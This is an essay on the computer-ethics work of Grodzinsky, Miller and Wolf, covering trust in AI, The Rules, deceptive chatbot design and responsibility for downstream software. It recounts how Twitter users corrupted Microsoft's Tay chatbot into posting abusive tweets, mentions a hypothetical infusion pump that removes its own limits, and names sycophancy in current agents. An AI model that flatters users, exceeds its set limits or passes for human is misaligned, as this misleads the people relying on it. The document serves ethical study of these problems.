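Many philosophers would say that the 2011 paper is not about trust. Following Annette Baier, they hold that only a person can betray you, so you can rely on a seat belt but not trust it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting argument. To be trustworthy, something must have the right motives, show goodwill or keep to moral obligations. On this view, AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so the question of whether they are trustworthy does not arise. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

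Viehoff (2023) observes that people readily say they trust Google Maps or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner. This usage is only weak evidence for the opposing view, since people also say they trust a rope.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf gave two answers to Baier's concern. In 2011 they used a wider concept, written in capitals as TRUST, which means delegating something important at a risk. Readers who find the word misleading can substitute "reliance" throughout without changing the advice on versions, testing and traceable decisions. Their later answer, in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (2012), addresses the concern more directly by describing computing artifacts as a medium through which people trust one another. On this account, a patient who relies on the pump is trusting its makers, who can betray her.

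This requires someone who can vouch for the machine. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this condition often fails in science. Scientists can depend on an instrument they don't understand as long as someone does understand it and takes responsibility for it, but many AI applications are too fast and complex for anyone to understand how they reach their results. She concludes that we can rely on these applications but not trust them, because trust requires an agent that can take responsibility. Her argument makes transparency the most important of the six attributes, because without it the trust between people that the 2012 paper describes has little basis.

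Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *Trust in Artificial Agents* (2020), which Zanotti and colleagues recommend as an overview and Koskinen cites as an account that allows trust in AI. Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the word "trust" for AI but treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct, though related, notions. Donati (2025) also looks for a middle position, in which dealings with autonomous agents are morally more complicated than relying on an object but fall short of genuine trust. Ferrario, writing at the end of 2025, found it somewhat disheartening that philosophers were still arguing about trust in AI.

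### The Rules

Grodzinsky also helped to develop a statement of developers' responsibility that people could sign. Miller (2011) reports in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* that in March 2010 a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began a short statement on the ethics of developing computer systems. Miller led the effort, and the statement became known as The Rules. By the time of the 2012 paper, which discusses the twenty-seventh version, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed it, including Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf. No organization owns The Rules, and unlike a professional code, it is open to computer users as well as professionals.

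There are five rules. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it. An individual's responsibility does not shrink just because more people become involved. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use. Everyone concerned must make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical system around the artifact, meaning the people, customs, laws and infrastructure it works with. Nobody who makes, promotes or evaluates an artifact should deceive users about it.

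The second rule directly addresses Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. If the self-rewriting pump harms a patient, the programmer, the manager who approved the release and the hospital that bought it are each responsible for whatever they could reasonably have foreseen. They cannot divide the blame into thirds.

A developer might also try to avoid responsibility by arguing that an effect was unforeseeable. In 2008 Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf held designers strongly responsible for agents whose behavior is hard to predict, while The Rules cover only effects that a person could reasonably foresee. The two positions are compatible if we describe the effect broadly enough. Anyone could foresee that a pump free to remove its own limits might one day give too much, even though nobody could foresee a dose of 4 units on the first press.

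The 2012 paper connects The Rules to trust and adds another level, LoAS, the view of society at large. Users trust developers to make an artifact that does what it should, and developers trust users not to put it to bizarre or dangerous uses. Both have obligations to third parties. The paper's test case is a 2010 attack on several financial companies that had cut ties with the website WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks supporters used Facebook to share software that flooded the companies' websites with messages until hardly any customers could get in. Attackers usually install such software secretly, so the computer's owner is not a knowing user. The WikiLeaks supporters installed it on purpose, which made them responsible under the third rule. They trusted the software's developers to act for them, and customers who could not reach their money had reason to trust everyone involved somewhat less.

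The Rules can be very demanding. Large quantum computers could break the most common forms of encryption, and the paper suggests that their developers are morally responsible for that and for its effects on the world's economies. A physicist improving one component might fairly ask how much of this responsibility is hers, and the only guidance in The Rules is that it depends on what she could foresee.

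Grodzinsky and her colleagues were cautious about what the document could achieve. Those who had signed it so far already had an insider's knowledge of computing. If computing professionals resisted the responsibilities it lists, the public might trust those professionals less. Grodzinsky and her colleagues planned to look for empirical evidence of how much trustworthiness matters to society.

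## 2014 to 2025: deception, the Tay chatbot and AI reused by others

People who signed The Rules agreed that nobody should deceive users about a computing artifact. But many programs rely partly on pretense. In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, first published online in February 2014, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) asked when a developer may build a pretense into a program.

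### Software that passes for a person

Grodzinsky and her colleagues counted it as deception when a machine's behavior leads someone to believe that the machine is human or some other living thing, or to act as if it were. They focused mainly on cases where developers mean to deceive users and succeed. For example, a pharmacy's chat program might have a woman's name and photograph and pause before each answer as though somebody were typing. If the developer added the unnecessary pause to make customers think a person was answering, and they do, the developer has deceived them. In *Behind the Mask*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2015) raised related concerns about robots that can masquerade as human, because people who meet one cannot be sure what it is.

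Writers on technology use "enchantment" for the hold that a clever device can have over people who don't see how it works. The 2015 paper warns that enchanted users are likely to make bad decisions. If trusting a program means delegating a task to it, as in the authors' 2011 account, good grounds for trust must bear on how well the program will do the task. The pharmacy's customer can't judge from the photograph and the pause whether the program can identify drug interactions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about current AI agents, which can appear confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they are competent.

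The authors consider deception unacceptable by default, and developers must make a strong case that any exception is harmless or beneficial. A decoy server that wastes an intruder's time would probably qualify, but the pharmacy's pause probably would not if the developer's best argument is that customers stay longer. However, a developer who profits from a deception is a poor judge of whether it is justified. The authors also wanted a policy framework soon because they expected machines to become more human-like.

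*(Un)making AI Magic* (2024), a taxonomy for people who design AI products, repeats the warning and adds that an air of magic hides exploitative work and environmental damage.

Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, doubted that "deception" was the best word. He compared designers to stage magicians and users to people who help perform the trick, so both are responsible for the illusion, though he granted that some people have more power to deceive than others. The comparison fits a video game, whose players want an illusion, but it fits the pharmacy badly because a customer with a question about her pills does not want one.

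Coeckelbergh also pointed out that people become attached to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that nobody designed to create such an illusion. The 2015 rule covers only deceptions that developers plan, so it does not apply to this case.

### Deception without intent

Judith Simon, an ethicist of information technology at the University of Hamburg, includes such cases in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), an essay for the Blog of the APA. She knew the trio's work because she had edited the handbook in which Grodzinsky and colleagues published their 2020 chapter on trust.

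People may take a chatbot for a human, such as a customer agent or, more worryingly, a psychotherapist. Or they may know it is a program but still credit it with understanding or empathy that, in Simon's view, it only simulates. Users of ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, did this too, and their reaction turned him into an early critic of AI. Simon also includes false content made with AI, such as a faked video or a scientific paper with invented references. Her remaining type is confusion about what a tool does. A search engine finds existing texts, while a language model composes new ones. If a company builds such a model into an email program, Simon asks, how can you be sure that the message you "found" existed before you searched? Many chatbots now run real searches and link to the results, which reduces this confusion but does not end it, because the model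 still writes the summary.

Simon gives three reasons for dropping intent from the definition of deception. Unintended deception can do as much harm, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company meant to deceive, and a definition without intent makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She draws a comparison with discrimination law, where one doctrine requires proof that an employer meant to discriminate and another is based on how a practice affects different groups. She concedes that her definition makes it harder to distinguish being deceived from making a mistake.

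Her account is more useful after the harm, when people are asking who should be held responsible. The 2015 rule applies before release, while the developer can still take the photograph down. At that stage it makes sense to start with intended effects, because nobody can write a justification for an effect they have not thought of. Neither approach deals easily with the faked video, because the person deceiving others is usually the user who ordered it. Grodzinsky later took up the question of how much of the blame belongs to the developer.

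### The robot and the hole

Researchers can also mislead the public by how they describe a machine. In 2014 Alan Winfield and two colleagues described a robot that used an internal model to predict the consequences of its possible actions before selecting one. In an experiment that attracted publicity, a simulated robot tried to keep simulated humans from falling into a hole. This raised the question of whether the robot was making ethical decisions.

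In a 2017 paper whose title calls the case an "ethical trap" for roboticists and not for robots, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued that it was misleading to suggest that the robot was making ethical decisions. They accepted that computers make decisions, in the sense that they choose between options, but argued that an ethical decision has to be part of a process through which the agent develops ethical expertise. They found no such process in the experiment.

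Changing the labels illustrates their point. If the humans were called packages and the hole a gap in a loading dock, the same program would select the same movements. Unless someone alters the program, it will also be no better at identifying what matters in a rescue after a hundred rescues than after one. This is close to Grodzinsky's view of practical wisdom in her 1999 paper.

The standard may be too strict. A woman who pulls a stranger back from a ledge has made an ethical decision even if she learns nothing from it. The authors could answer that she draws on expertise she has been building since childhood. But then a robot could meet their standard only by changing itself through its own decisions, and in 2011 they had urged developers to restrict that kind of software. So they would object to calling the fixed robot ethical, and in almost all situations they would also object to releasing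 a robot that might meet their standard.

### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot designed to talk with people on Twitter and pick up their habits of speech. Some users taught it abusive language, and it began to post racist, sexist and anti-Semitic tweets. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) analyzed the case in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, published in September 2017 in *Computers and Society*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, and again a month later in *ORBIT Journal*.

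They called Tay learning software, meaning software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and argued that developers who release such software to the public owe "an additional burden of care". They contrasted it with ordinary software, which a company tests in-house and whose code doesn't change after release unless the company patches it. Some people understand that code well enough to trace an error to its cause, so the company can patch further errors that beta testers may find. Learning software keeps changing while people use it. It typically includes a neural network, so even skilled developers may not know which part of the program produced a bad answer or how to correct it quickly. A company therefore can't rely on bug reports and patches as it would with ordinary software.

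Peter Lee, writing for Microsoft, said that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people who exploited a vulnerability, but he also took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

Miller and his coauthors answered that learning software always has this sort of vulnerability. Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have expected that Tay might behave in unforeseen ways, and reduced that risk before release. They adapted the legal maxim about ignorance of the law to read "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse." They also quoted their own warnings from 2008 and 2011, the second of which fits Tay very well. Lee's list of precautions weakens the charge of recklessness,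 since a company that does user studies and stress tests is at least trying, but those tests dealt with the program before the public began to change it.

Their case for monitoring was also sound. Microsoft had expected to learn the most once Tay was online, so it should at least have had people watch it closely, especially in the first 24 hours. With such monitoring, they claimed, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers, seeing no sign of success, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune. That would have required someone to read each tweet before it went out, which is more than watching. It would have slowed Tay down and limited how many people it could talk to, but given what happened, those limits would have been reasonable. They also suspected that Microsoft might have acted only because of the outcry, and they did not think a web page for reporting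 problems was enough.

They also applied the deception rule. Tay's account identified it as a bot, but readers had to make an effort to find the notice, while a picture of a young white woman accompanied every tweet. They called this at least an attempt at implicit deception. But it had little to do with what went wrong, since the people who corrupted Tay presumably knew they were training a program and found that fun.

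### What the developers of learning software owe

The paper ends with four duties. One is for developers to control the environment in which the software first learns. The authors used Floridi's idea of arranging a system so that it gathers people's good actions and isolates their bad ones. Microsoft could have tested Tay with consenting volunteers, regulating what they said to it, changing one variable at a time and recording the results. Universities already require a review board to approve experiments on people, and the authors thought such a board would likely have objected to Tay.

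Grodzinsky and her co-authors preferred the approach of Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to score posts as positive or negative and blocked those whose scores passed a cutoff. The software did not speak in public, so a mistake harmed only the person whose post it blocked, and Grodzinsky and her co-authors suggested an appeals process for such cases. Candid was safer than Tay, but it was not quite the alternative they took it for, because Microsoft wanted a program that could hold a conversation and Candid's software learned to classify posts.

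They also asked for better laws, and for something like a review board for all learning software that deals with the public. Their example was the fatal crash of a Tesla whose autopilot had failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. Autopilot was not learning software, but the case shows that an experiment can endanger both people who chose to take part, like the Tesla's driver, and people who did not, like the truck's driver.

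Developers should be unusually open about what they do not know. A board can't review a system properly if the company tells it only what the software does well. Learning software needs more testing, filtering and safety features than other software, and longer lead times. Developers should release it to a limited public at first, and warn people about its vulnerabilities as well as advertise its advantages.

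According to the paper, at least the developers, the trainers and the learning software itself share the responsibility. Including the software is surprising, because the three authors had worked hard to keep attention on people. Its inclusion comes from Floridi's framework, which starts from what contributed to an outcome and leaves intentions aside, but all four duties still fall on humans.

### Are today's chatbots learning software?

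Present-day chatbots mostly do not fit the term as the authors used it. They run on language models, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights in training, and they usually stay fixed from release until the next update. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights, only the text the model works from, which includes the conversation so far and, in many products, notes saved from earlier ones.

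| What changes | Who changes it | Who meets the result | Can the developer test it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's program | People on Twitter | Anyone on Twitter | No |
| The conversation so far | The user | That user | Only on samples |
| Saved notes | The user, through the chatbot | That user, in later conversations | Only on samples |
| The model's weights | The developer, in an update | All users | Yes |

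Like the hospital pump with the fixed table, such a chatbot can change its state during use but not its rules. By the 2008 argument, this increases the developer's responsibility, because the developer can no longer say that the public rewrote the program. If a company trains its next model on users' conversations, the public does help to change the program, but the company has time to select the data and test the result.

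Half of the case for extra care therefore no longer applies, since a company can test the model it releases and withdraw it if necessary. The other half still applies because the model is still opaque and no test covers every conversation. Human monitoring is also harder than it was for Tay, whose tweets thousands of people could see and complain about. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* describes a less visible failure, sycophancy, in which a system reinforces agreement with the user when a correction would be more useful. This can happen in a private conversation with someone who is pleased with the answers and has no reason to report them.

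### When others build on the software

*On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) examines how far developers are responsible for what others do with their software after its release. It discusses Tay and two other cases. In one, Facebook's developers wrote an interface that let other programs use Facebook's data, and the firm Cambridge Analytica misused it to influence voters. In the other, Amazon employees objected to selling face recognition software to the police.

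Wolf and colleagues adapted a model by Floridi, which traces responsibility for an outcome back through the network of people and programs that produced it. The tracing stops at the inputs, the things that already existed when the network began its work. They called this the Fixed History model. One such input is a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run. If someone uses a compiler to build a harmful program, the compiler's developers bear little responsibility. In the Chained History model, the software used as an input is itself the outcome of an earlier network, and responsibility can pass back through that network to its developers. Wolf and colleagues placed all three of their cases under the Chained History model.

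Five features of the software help in choosing between the models. Developers bear less responsibility if their software is close to the hardware or serves general purposes. They bear more if it is risky, handles sensitive data, or goes to users they neither know nor control. The authors compared software close to the hardware to paint and brushes, which work equally well for a welcome sign or a racist one. But if a spray paint proved especially useful for graffiti and its maker did nothing to discourage that use, the maker would share some blame.

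In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf applied these features to AI. The conference program, Illinois Tech's *CEPE 2023* (2023), lists their talk for May 16, 2023. Closeness to the hardware did not seem relevant. Risk, data and lack of control over users all favored the Chained History model, and only the general-purpose nature of AI weighed against it. They called AI inherently risky because "it changes as it acquires new information", which was true of Tay but mostly not of the language models they then discussed. They could have argued for the risk from the models' opacity and number of users instead.

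Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights and a contractor turns the model into a program that tells patients whether to see a doctor. The program gives bad advice to a patient with chest pains. The contractor chose a dangerous use and should have tested the program for it. The laboratory made a general tool, but it chose the training data and knew it could not control who would use the model. On the authors' reading, the laboratory is in the chain of responsibility. How much blame it bears is harder to say, because the features are not ranked by importance and can support different conclusions.

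Grodzinsky and her two co-authors looked for finer distinctions in the work of Trystan Goetze, who compares developers to parents. A parent may feel ashamed of what a grown child has done, and feel called on to answer for it, without being to blame. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility. Grodzinsky and her co-authors thought the idea might apply to someone who contributed to open source machine learning software that a stranger then put to harmful use, but not to someone who wrote a program to take control of heart pacemakers without authorization, if another person used it to kill. They also thought that developers of learning systems could not claim it automatically, since those who have not worked to anticipate and reduce the risks are more directly accountable.

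By 2023, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf were stricter with open source developers than they had been in 2003, when they thought it was too much to ask developers to police the uses of an operating system. David Widder and colleagues had interviewed people who worked on an open source program for making deepfakes. Some said that the license forbade them to control what users did, that someone else would build the program if they did not, or that a tool's ethics are up to its user. The three replied that giving up control increases a developer's responsibility, and that a license may end a developer's legal connection to later users but leaves a strong ethical one. Their two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an operating system has countless uses and a deepfake program has few. Still, they now treated ignorance of future users as a reason to expect more of developers, rather than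 less as they had in 2003.

The paper's other addition concerns training data. Following Emily Bender and colleagues, the authors argued that choosing the text for a language model is a sort of programming. Even if no single web page is sensitive, a collection that overrepresents young American men, as they said the data for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 did, may later harm the people it leaves out. They wanted developers to select and document the text deliberately rather than leave the choice to a web crawler.

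They closed with a bug from March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed an error in an open source library and wrote that "we feel awful about this". They took him to feel awful but not responsible, which is a lot to read into a short post that also said "we" had the issue. They did not apply their own five features to the case, though it would have been a good test. The library's developers made something general, and OpenAI chose to use it in a product that held private conversations, so most of the responsibility seems to be OpenAI's. They had also promised cases from surveillance and social media in the conference abstract, but did not work through them in the finished paper.

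### The Weizenbaum Award

On January 16, 2025, INSEIT announced that Grodzinsky had won that year's Weizenbaum Award, named after the creator of ELIZA. In their Tay paper, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had cited Weizenbaum among those who called for caution about new technology. The society mentioned her international presentations on autonomous agency, open source, privacy, intellectual property and the responsibility of software developers. It also announced that she would give the Weizenbaum Address in September 2025 at the CEPE conference, hosted by the University of Rome Tor Vergata. The conference listed her as a keynote speaker with the moral philosopher Mario De Caro and the media scholar Derrick de Kerckhove.
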